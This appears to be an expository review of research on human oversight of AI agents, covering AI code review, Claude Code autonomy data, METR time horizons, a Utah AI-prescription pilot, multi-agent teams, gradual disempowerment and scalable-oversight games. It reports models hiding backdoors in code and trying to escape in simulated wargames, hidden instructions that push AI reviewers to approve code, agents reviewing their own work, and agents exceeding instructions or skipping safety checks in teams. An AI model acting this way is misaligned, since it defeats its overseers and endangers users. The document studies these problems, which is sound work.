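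The acceptance rate for CodeRabbit's comments rose by about half a percentage point a month from September 2023 to September 2025. Among rejected comments, the share that were invalid (non-existent problems, repeats and irrelevant points) fell, while the share that conflicted with the developer's plans or preferences rose. These trends imply that nearly all the increase in acceptance came from fewer invalid comments, and that such conflicts remained about as common. Better models may keep reducing invalid comments, but a model lacks the information that a program is a prototype unless someone has supplied it or written it down.

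Lin and colleagues also trained small language models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a project could hide them before anyone read them. The best model did fairly well, scoring 76% on a measure that combines missed rejections and false alarms. Such a filter would save reading time, but if developers tend to dismiss a certain kind of correct warning, the filter will learn to hide it. Training on Community Notes ratings has the same weakness.

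### Faster decisions

AI reviewers might still be worthwhile if they make review quicker without making it worse. Zhong, Noei and colleagues, who also studied the review conversations, tested this in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026), using 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects between May 2022 and February 2026. They divided each project's history into a period before AI reviewers, one with language models that only wrote comments, and one with agents that could also look up other files and run tools. They measured speed in days per thousand lines of changed code.

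| How the project adopted AI reviewers | Share of projects | Before AI | With agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 8.5 days | 6.0 days |
| Rapidly, once agents were available | 32% | 10.4 days | 5.9 days |
| Rapidly, with the earlier language models | 22% | 5.4 days | 5.3 days (not significant) |

Projects in the first two groups became faster, but they had started slowest, and all three groups ended up at nearly the same speed. The study did not compare these projects with any that never used AI reviewers, so some of the gain could have come from other changes over those years.

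The measure can also improve because changes get larger, even if no one decides sooner. A team that takes two days over a 500-line change scores four days per thousand lines, but if its changes grow to 1,000 lines and still take two days, it scores two. In these two groups, reviews that involved agents were more likely to concern large changes. Some of the speed-up was probably real, though, because reviews that an agent started, or that several agents took part in, were also less likely to last more than two days.

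Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, but they measured it by counting "review smells" rather than bugs. These are warning signs in the review process, such as a missing description or a change of more than 500 lines. The smell that increased most was "review buddies", where the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It appeared in 16% of reviews by people alone and 53% of those that involved agents. An AI reviewer that a project runs on every pull request automatically meets this definition. Relying on one AI could narrow the range of criticism that authors receive, but the increase doesn't show that more bugs got through.

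The conversations show more about where the time went. In reviews that an agent started, or that several agents took part in, agents usually inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person then replied with one short comment. One person replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." That person approved the change, apparently relying on the AI's description, and the project merged it.

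### More code and shallower reading

Developers' accounts help explain such approvals. Agarwal and colleagues used AI to help analyse 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and built a theory of how agents affect review. The theory starts with agents multiplying the code each developer can produce while the number of reviewers stays the same. One writer described an engineer facing 200 AI-written pull requests in a single work cycle as "skimming, not reading".

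AI-written code is more tempting to skim because it can be neat and conventional even when it is wrong, whereas an inexperienced programmer's mistakes often come with untidy code, which gives reviewers a reason to look closely. AI-written code may also lack a human author who can explain why it works as it does, so a conscientious reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning. This takes longer, and there is also more code to read.

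The theory also describes a loop in which reviewers who skim learn less about the program, become worse at reviewing the next change, and so have more reason to skim. Shen and Tamkin's experiment, in which developers who used AI learned less about a new programming library, makes this plausible, but nobody has followed reviewers for long enough to observe the whole cycle. People who write online about code review may have unusually strong opinions or a product to sell, so the theory is useful for generating hypotheses but not for estimating how common these problems are.

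Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 developers in 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* Most had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests, and 78% reported having more pull requests to review since these became common. Half said they would postpone or skip an AI-written pull request if it was very large and the author hadn't divided it into manageable parts.

Respondents were also warier of AI-written code than of human-written code. They rated how willing they would be to accept various changes without further explanation once the automated tests had passed:

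| Type of change | Likely to accept from a person | Likely to accept from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Reorganising code without changing what it does | 52% | 20% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The biggest gap is for reorganised code, where a reviewer has to trust the claim that nothing else has changed. The survey probably exaggerates these gaps, since the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about a human explanation. It also measures only what developers say they do, and a reviewer who sincerely believes in checking AI code closely may still skim it when tired.

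### Whether people should stop reviewing code

Monperrus accepts much of this diagnosis and concludes that human review of agent-written code slows the team down and gives it false assurance. On this view, reviewers face more code than they can read, and its mistakes are hard to spot by reading. They approve it because it looks right and the tests pass.

Monperrus proposes that agents replace people in reviewing pull requests, and argues that they can serve each purpose of human review at lower cost. They can look for bugs and security flaws, enforce a project's conventions and explain the code to anyone who asks. Unlike a person reading the changed lines, an agent can examine the whole program, run the tests, fix a fault and test again, at any hour. Agents would review every pull request, and a person would see a summary of what they had agreed, stepping in only if the agents were unsure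 or the change was risky. Human approval would still be required for high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code where the law requires a named person to be responsible.

Despite its title, the paper proposes keeping some human review. Its proposal is closer to the Swedish breast-screening trial, in which a risk score determined how much human attention each image received. Some of the practitioners that Agarwal and colleagues studied favour a similar policy, with people reading only the most important changes.

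The argument's weakest claim is that agents already find defects as well as people do. Monperrus cites their success at fixing real bugs in open-source projects, where the best agents solve over 80% of the problems in one well-known benchmark. But fixing a reported bug is a different task from noticing one that nobody has reported. Monperrus lists a direct comparison of agents and human reviewers as research still to do, and concedes that until then, claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence.

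Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, seem to offer evidence for the other side. In a sample from AIDev, projects merged 45% of the 281 pull requests that only AI had reviewed and 68% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. They suggest that irrelevant AI comments lead contributors to abandon their pull requests. But maintainers may not comment on pull requests they don't want to merge, which would leave AI as the only reviewer. Chowdhury and colleagues found few useful comments on most of the abandoned pull requests, but they didn't examine the merged ones, which may have had just as few. A low merge rate also isn't necessarily bad, since a good reviewer should stop bad code.

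One better objection concerns context. About a quarter of the rejected CodeRabbit comments criticised something the developer had done on purpose, and this kind of mistake did not become noticeably rarer as the tool improved. Teams could write down more of their plans for agents to read, but they would have to know in advance which facts an agent will need. In the payment program example, the reviewer remembered the bank's rule only after seeing that the delay was gone.

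AI reviewers may also lack independence. Monperrus recognises that models from the same family may share blind spots, and recommends requiring several different agents to agree. But in the few conversations Zhong and colleagues found where an agent reviewed agent-written code, 94% involved an agent reviewing its own work. Attackers could also hide instructions in the code that tell an AI reviewer to approve it, and Monperrus acknowledges that there is no complete defence against this.

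Monperrus points out that automated tests already block faulty code without a named person being accountable for each result. This is a fair reply about accountability for the decision to merge, but reviewers also care about who will maintain the code afterwards. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 42% said that before reviewing an AI-written pull request, they wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. If the code fails a year later, someone has to understand it well enough to repair it or to judge whether an agent's repair is safe.

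Shared understanding is the purpose of human review that is hardest to replace. Agents can explain any part of a program on request, and in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers who asked AI for explanations learned more than those who only asked for code. But developers have to know there is something to ask about, and human review shows them parts of the program they wouldn't otherwise have looked at. Monperrus calls the loss of review conversations a genuine risk and suggests making up for it with mentoring, design discussions and pair programming, which would use some of the time the team had saved.

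If reviewers only skim, however, they don't gain much understanding either, so both arrangements are imperfect. The repository studies can't show which is better because they record comments, speed and merges, but not the bugs that users later encounter. Monperrus proposes tracking the share of defects that reach users despite an agent's approval. A large company could also randomly assign routine pull requests to AI review alone or to both AI and human review. It could then compare the bugs that got through, as the Swedish trial compared interval cancers, and test some months later how well its developers could explain and repair the code in each group.

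## Usage records and pilots where AI acts with less supervision

Code review happens after an agent has finished a change, and many agent-written pull requests have no recorded review. Developers can also supervise an agent while it works, either by approving each step in advance or by watching it run and stepping in when something goes wrong. Watching suits an agent that takes many steps, but the records may not show whether a person was watching closely or had stopped paying attention.

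### From approving each step to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the period from a user's instruction until the agent stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

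Anthropic concludes that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when it goes wrong. Anthropic, which sells the agent, uses this interpretation to argue against rules that would require approval of every action. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. This suggests that approval is a weak safeguard if people accept most requests out of habit, though many of those requests may have deserved approval.

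The figures could also mean that people simply supervise less as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports the same figures under a heading that says experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions per turn can even rise while interruptions per action fall. If a new user interrupts 5% of turns and each turn contains five actions, that user steps in once every 100 actions. An experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns, each containing 12 actions, steps in once every 133. This is only an illustration, because the turn lengths are averages for novices and experts in Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which rated people's knowledge of the task, not their experience with the tool.

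Many interruptions also happen for reasons other than catching a mistake. The user supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions. The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and the user had already received enough help in 7%.

Other figures fit both readings. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude, doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction. Records from agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models are less reassuring. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions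 appeared irreversible, so people could undo most mistakes if they noticed them.

Interruption rates, like override rates, don't show whether people step in mostly when the AI is wrong. Researchers could test this by planting errors in an agent's work and counting how many users stop it in time. Anthropic acknowledges that the answer may differ outside software, because developers can test code, while in some fields checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

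The agent can also stop itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation. These stops don't require anyone to be watching, so they are useful when one person supervises a lot of work. But they help only when the agent detects that it is unsure, and in the experiments by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's confidence predicted its errors poorly.

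### What people need to know to direct an agent

Anthropic's later report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as what code to write. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction led to around ten actions.

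An AI model read the transcripts and rated how well each user seemed to know the subject of the task. An accountant who can specify exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must follow would count as an expert, even if they have never programmed. A session counted as a verified success only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Result | Novices | Intermediate users to experts |
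|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so working knowledge of the subject helped nearly as much as mastery. A software background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

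Some of the gap between novices and experts may come from how Anthropic measured it. The model rated users' expertise partly by what they asked Claude to verify, so users who asked for tests were more likely to count as experts. They were also more likely to end the session with passing tests, which counted as verified success. The gap in partial success doesn't depend on such evidence, which suggests that knowledge of the subject does help.

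A session can also succeed without the user controlling everything the agent did. The accountant can notice that a total is wrong, but probably not that the script leaves clients' data open to anyone on the network, because the agent made that choice in code the accountant can't read. The report has no data on what happened to the code afterwards. It also excludes sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of activity and have the least supervision.

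### Longer tasks are harder to check

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, short enough for someone to watch. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, which is longer than most people will watch a screen.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how difficult a task agents can complete. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers time human experts on tasks of different lengths and estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about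 one hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. An error of that size would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

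When an agent has a 27-hour horizon, checking its work often and checking only at the end both have drawbacks. If the agent is equally likely to go wrong in each hour's worth of work, a 50% success rate over 27 hours implies a failure rate of about 2.5% per hour. A supervisor who checks every hour's worth will find nothing wrong 39 times out of 40, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Waiting until the end means an even chance of receiving failed work, with more than three working days' worth to examine. That would take nearly three hours if checking takes a tenth as long as doing the task. By the end of the task, an early mistake may also have affected everything built on it.

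METR knows which half of the attempts failed because its tasks have checkable answers, which users often lack. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, none of which its staff considered useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Agents are therefore strongest on work that is easiest to check automatically, and a long time horizon on such work doesn't mean that people can leave an agent alone for as long on work that needs judgment.

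Everyday work may also be harder for agents than test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, but an organisation deciding how long to leave an agent unsupervised would do better to measure failures in its own work than to rely on a benchmark.

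### Prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah reduces supervision on a schedule. Since October 2026, the company Nolla Health has offered adults in the state AI-issued prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data, can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and doesn't treat severe acne.

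*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot with three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it reaches the patient. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

How much can these stages reveal? If the AI makes errors at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* prescriptions contain none is

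(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

When this chance is below 5%, a clean record rules out that error rate at 95% confidence. Solving for *p* gives a limit of roughly 3/*n*. A few errors raise the limit considerably:

| Errors found | Highest plausible error rate after 100 patients | After 400 patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0.75% |
| One | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| In 4% of cases | About 9% | About 6% |

The 400 patients are the 101st through the 500th. ASCO AI in Oncology describes the second stage as covering 500 patients. If that means 500 after the first 100, a clean record would lower the limit to 0.6%.

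A clean record is unlikely, though. The company says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of 100 patients in a row without any disagreement would be less than 2%. Such a run would be some reason to suspect that the physician had stopped checking. Not every disagreement is an AI error, since two dermatologists may choose different creams for the same patient.

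The table also assumes that the physician catches every error. If the physician catches only half, a clean record rules out error rates above about 6% after 100 patients and 1.5% after 400. The experiments on wrong advice suggest that physicians who see the AI's choice before making their own may miss more errors than they expect. To estimate how many errors physicians miss, the pilot's organizers could have a second physician prescribe for some patients without seeing the AI's answer.

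Even an error rate of 0.75% means up to 75 wrong prescriptions among 10,000 patients. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes do little harm and patients can stop the treatment, but it would not be for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. If an AI made a dangerous error once in 5,000 prescriptions, there would be less than a 10% chance of one occurring among the first 500 patients. Ruling out that rate would take about 15,000 prescriptions without such an error.

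The weekly samples have to reveal any later decline, for example after a software update or a change in who uses the app. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate has risen to 2%, about two in three weekly samples will contain no errors. The programme would have to add up results over many weeks to notice the rise, and the AI would keep prescribing in the meantime. The schedule also reduces scrutiny based on when a patient joins, whereas the triage in Swedish breast screening gave more attention to riskier images. The physician could always review the cases where the AI's confidence is lowest and sample the rest, provided that confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

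A staged schedule is a safeguard only if bad results can stop it. ASCO AI in Oncology's account gives patient numbers for each stage but no error rate that would halt the pilot or return it to an earlier stage. The Swedish screening trial set such a limit for cancer detection in advance.

The company remains responsible for harm. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months, but patients who suffer physical harm can still seek legal remedies under the laws it doesn't waive. The agreement can't waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the system might count as a medical device that needs federal review.

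Utah is also considering permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill from November that distinguishes AI that assists a clinician, AI that acts under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the action, and AI that diagnoses or prescribes without meaningful review. Meaningful review requires a licensed clinician to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. By that definition, only the first 100 patients in the acne pilot receive meaningful review. Later reviews can improve the system and may lead to a corrected prescription, but they happen too late to stop a wrong one from going out.

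### Teams of agents

One person can supervise more work by giving it to a team of agents that coordinate among themselves. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) used five Claude models to test whether such a team takes as much care as a single agent. In each team, a manager agent divided a programming job among eight others running on the same model.

One job was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between missing patients and exceeding the budget. In the test set, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even with the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average comes to $1,445.

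Teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 35 or 36 points for the next two, and only one to five points for the two weakest. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing a model alone, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave on another task.

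Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts. They were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis job but much less of the gap on the news job. The AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

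Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis job. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Having a safety lead made agents more likely to test and repair the program, and the written requirements seem to have made their individual choices more cautious.

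Agents can also work for different people who share a resource. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had their own. They ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. The figures below are for the model Claude Opus 5, with team members able to send messages:

| Shared resource | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What helped the team |
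|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for merging code | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | Stricter booking instructions (95.3%) |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team of agents did. In teams, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading the message. Putting one agent in charge of checkout did no better than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 cases, compared with 46% for a plain rerun.

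When the number of agents sharing a computing budget grew from four to 16, the proportion that took any action fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for one of OpenAI's models. With a lead agent that ranked jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed a single agent, but teams of 16 did not.

More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when they could not send messages and relied on shared patient notes. The remedies that worked addressed the specific failure in each setting, and Paliskara and colleagues found them by studying failures they could replay. An organisation that deploys agents in a new setting won't know in advance which remedy it needs.

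Neither set of experiments had a human supervisor, so they don't show how well a person could manage the agents. A person supervising one agent would have trouble seeing the problem, because each agent can follow its own instructions while the group's result gets worse. Agents have exceeded their instructions outside experiments too, sometimes causing serious harm.

A lead is easiest to appoint when all the agents belong to one organisation. Patients whose agents compete for the same clinic appointments have no common manager, and if they had one, some might gain by ignoring it. The clinic can still set calendar rules for every agent, such as refusing a booking until the agent has read the messages about it.

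## Theoretical arguments about whether human control survives scale

Agents probably become harder to supervise as they produce more, because reviewers have limited time. Suppose ten reviewers at a software company each have two hours a day to check agents' changes, or 1,200 minutes in total. They can spend 20 minutes on each of 60 changes. If the agents produce 240 changes a day, the reviewers can spend five minutes on each, or keep to 20 minutes and leave 180 unread. Hiring 30 more reviewers would allow 20 minutes per change until output grew again, but their wages would use up much of what the company saved by using agents.

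Like Community Notes, which ran short of raters, Anthropic ran into this limit when it used its models to look for security flaws in open-source software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. The remaining reports have no effect until someone reviews them, but when people fall behind an agent that can merge its own code, the unreviewed code takes effect anyway.

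*The CASE Framework* (2026) bases a general argument on the principle from cybernetics, the study of control systems, that a supervisor's responses must be at least as varied as the behaviour they regulate. Agents' possible behaviours multiply as a company adds agents and tools. If each agent can take ten different actions, two can combine them in 100 ways and 20 in 10<sup>20</sup> ways. A person's capacity stays fixed, so the paper concludes that unaided oversight fails for mathematical reasons rather than because of poor management.

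But one rule can cover a huge number of combinations, so a supervisor doesn't need a separate response to each. For example, a payment system can block any unsigned transfer above $1,000. The paper's conclusion applies only to people without such help. The paper recommends limiting what agents can do, giving supervisors better tools, and having each team oversee its own agents.

Another answer is to save human attention for the choices that matter most. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people rule on decisions, "which are rare", and leave individual changes to automatic checks. If only 12 of the 240 daily changes alter a decision, such as what customer data the program stores, the ten reviewers can spend 100 minutes on each.

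Someone or something still has to find those 12. The paper proposes that the team record every lasting choice that agents rely on, so that an agent can refer a conflicting change to a person. A change that conflicts with an unrecorded choice, such as deleting the delay in the payment program, would still be among the changes that nobody reads.

### Competition to remove the slow step

Competition may lead companies to drop human reviewers even when they can afford enough of them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms with strict human oversight to lose business to firms that give AI more control. AI systems can work without rest, and copying a trained system costs far less than training another person.

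This pressure can do harm when a review also protects people outside the firm. Suppose that reviewing a change costs a firm $30 and prevents an average of $20 in losses to the firm and $40 in losses to its customers. A rival that drops the review saves $10 per change and can charge less. Competition then removes a review that prevented $60 in losses for $30. A law that made firms pay for their customers' losses would reverse the incentive.

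Competition threatens oversight most when failures mainly hurt outsiders, or appear long after the firm has saved money by cutting oversight. When customers can see failures and switch to another firm, competition can favour careful firms. Removing the person is sometimes the right choice, since someone who overrides a very accurate AI can easily make the results worse.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower effect they call anticipatory disinvestment. People who expect AI to take over a task have less reason to learn it, and employers have less reason to train them. A hospital that expects AI to read all its scans in ten years may train fewer radiologists now. If the AI turns out to need supervision, too few people will be able to provide it.

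### Gradual disempowerment

The larger argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* concerns whole societies. It has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
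3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can spread. A company can use economic power to change the law, for example, and then use the new law to gain more economic power.
6. If enough of these systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the ability to influence their future, or even to meet their basic needs.

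The argument depends mostly on its second and third steps. Governments tax their citizens' incomes, so they benefit when citizens are educated and productive. They also need soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. A government that taxed AI companies' profits and policed the streets with AI would not need its citizens' taxes or their willingness to carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

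One objection is that earlier machines also replaced workers, who found other jobs and became richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines took over narrow tasks, while AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people. They accept that people might still grow richer, through shares or public payments, while losing their say over what the economy is for, which they call relative disempowerment.

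Kulveit and colleagues argue that the systems may not correct one another. If the state taxed AI companies and shared the money, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They also note that a system can influence the ones that are supposed to correct it, as when tobacco companies spent decades shaping both policy and public attitudes.

The theory is harder to apply to pensioners, who do little paid work but receive heavy public spending in democracies, partly because they vote. Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, perhaps because its democratic institutions were older than its oil industry. So political rights can outlast a state's economic dependence on the people who hold them, at least for some groups and countries. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and Norway still relies on its people to staff its government and army,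 so neither case shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone's work.

Another reply is that good AI advisers would warn people about the danger and help them act together. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests. But an adviser may correctly tell a company that it will lose customers unless it automates, and every rival may get the same advice. In the experiments with shared resources, agents that each served one user often did worse as a group than a single agent serving everyone.

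The argument gives good reason to expect that people would lose bargaining power, but weaker reason to expect that the loss would be permanent, since that depends on every attempt to recover failing. It also shows why success within one arrangement isn't enough. A clinic could cut its clinicians to a tenth of their former number while keeping those who remain informed and in control. Studies of that clinic would find nothing wrong, even if the same change across the economy left most people with little influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose society-wide metrics, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

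### Rules that require a human overseer

Governments often respond to worries about automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found that people generally can't do the oversight required. Green also found that the policies give agencies a reason to adopt flawed or controversial systems, because having a person involved makes those systems look safe.

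Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag possible fraud, and an official with three minutes per case must approve each decision to stop a payment. The office can tell the public that a person makes every decision. When the office wrongly cuts off a family, both it and the company that sold the software can blame the official, who had no realistic chance of spotting the error. Without the official, the office might have had to show that the software was accurate enough to use by itself.

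Whether such a rule does harm depends on what would have happened without it. The rule made things worse if public opposition would otherwise have stopped the office from buying the software. But if the office would have used the software anyway, with nobody checking it, even a hurried official may catch a few obvious mistakes.

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption. The benefits office could give its officials past cases with known errors and count how many they catch with three minutes for each case. *The CASE Framework* would likewise have companies measure their capacity for oversight and block any deployment that exceeds it. Both proposals allow that oversight may work in some places. The Swedish breast-screening trial supplied this kind of evidence before other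 programmes had to decide, but its results applied to trained radiologists reading one kind of image, so an agency with a different task would need its own test.

### AI that helps people judge AI

If people can't check everything unaided, AI might help them. In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a judge, who may know less than either, decides which is right. Suppose one AI claims that a 300-page contract has no penalty for late delivery, and the other quotes a penalty clause on page 212. The judge then has to read only that page. In assisted rating, one AI produces an answer and another lists possible faults for the person grading it. Both methods rely on a criticism being easier to check than to find. They fail if neither AI mentions the real problem, or if a wrong argument is easier to follow than the right one.

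In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, short explanations helped people mostly where the model was already right, which is a reason to worry about the second kind of failure.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. AI models played both roles in four games. The researchers rated each model's skill at each game with Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. An overseer with a score of *G* beats an opponent with a score of *H* with probability

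1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

Equal scores give an even chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about one game in 11. To measure general ability, they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
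|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to find a secret enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher success rate than the others, but on these figures it adds almost nothing at that gap, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Success rates fall further as the gap widens.

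In the main debate test, stronger judges were more accurate, while stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, stronger attackers won more often because more of their hidden faults worked as intended. Among the faults that worked, those from stronger models were no harder to detect. Human judges' abilities won't improve with each new model. If the debate result held for people, better AI debaters would not make their task harder, though they might not make it easier either.

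These were simple games with models from 2025 or earlier, and the models deceived because the researchers told them to. Many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person, so the percentages are a poor forecast of how people would do in a real company. The experiments support the narrower claim that the effect of a capability gap depends heavily on how the task is designed.

The estimates in the table already allow for a further technique, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Each step is easier than one big jump, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. By the formula that Engels and colleagues use, the benefit depends on how much the game favours the overseer:

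| Success against an equally capable opponent | Against a target 500 points stronger, in one step | With the best number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 15% | 18% (two steps at 43% each) |
| 95% | 50% | 66% (three steps at 87% each) |

If the game favours the opponent, extra steps don't help. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but models that learned from similar data may miss the same problems, and AI overseers may leave checks to one another, as agents in teams did. In a chain of overseers, a person can inspect only the first and has to trust that the rest passed good judgment along.

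### Checking the specification and leaving the proof to a machine

In some work, a computer can check the result without judgment. One example is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only one. A program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before, so people have to read only the specification, which states what the proof is supposed to establish.

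Writing such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which developers use as shared components in their programs. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. The proofs are 180 million lines long (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The ten reviewers from the earlier example would need 2,500 working days to read them at one line a second for two hours a day, but they don't have to because a proof checker checks the proofs.

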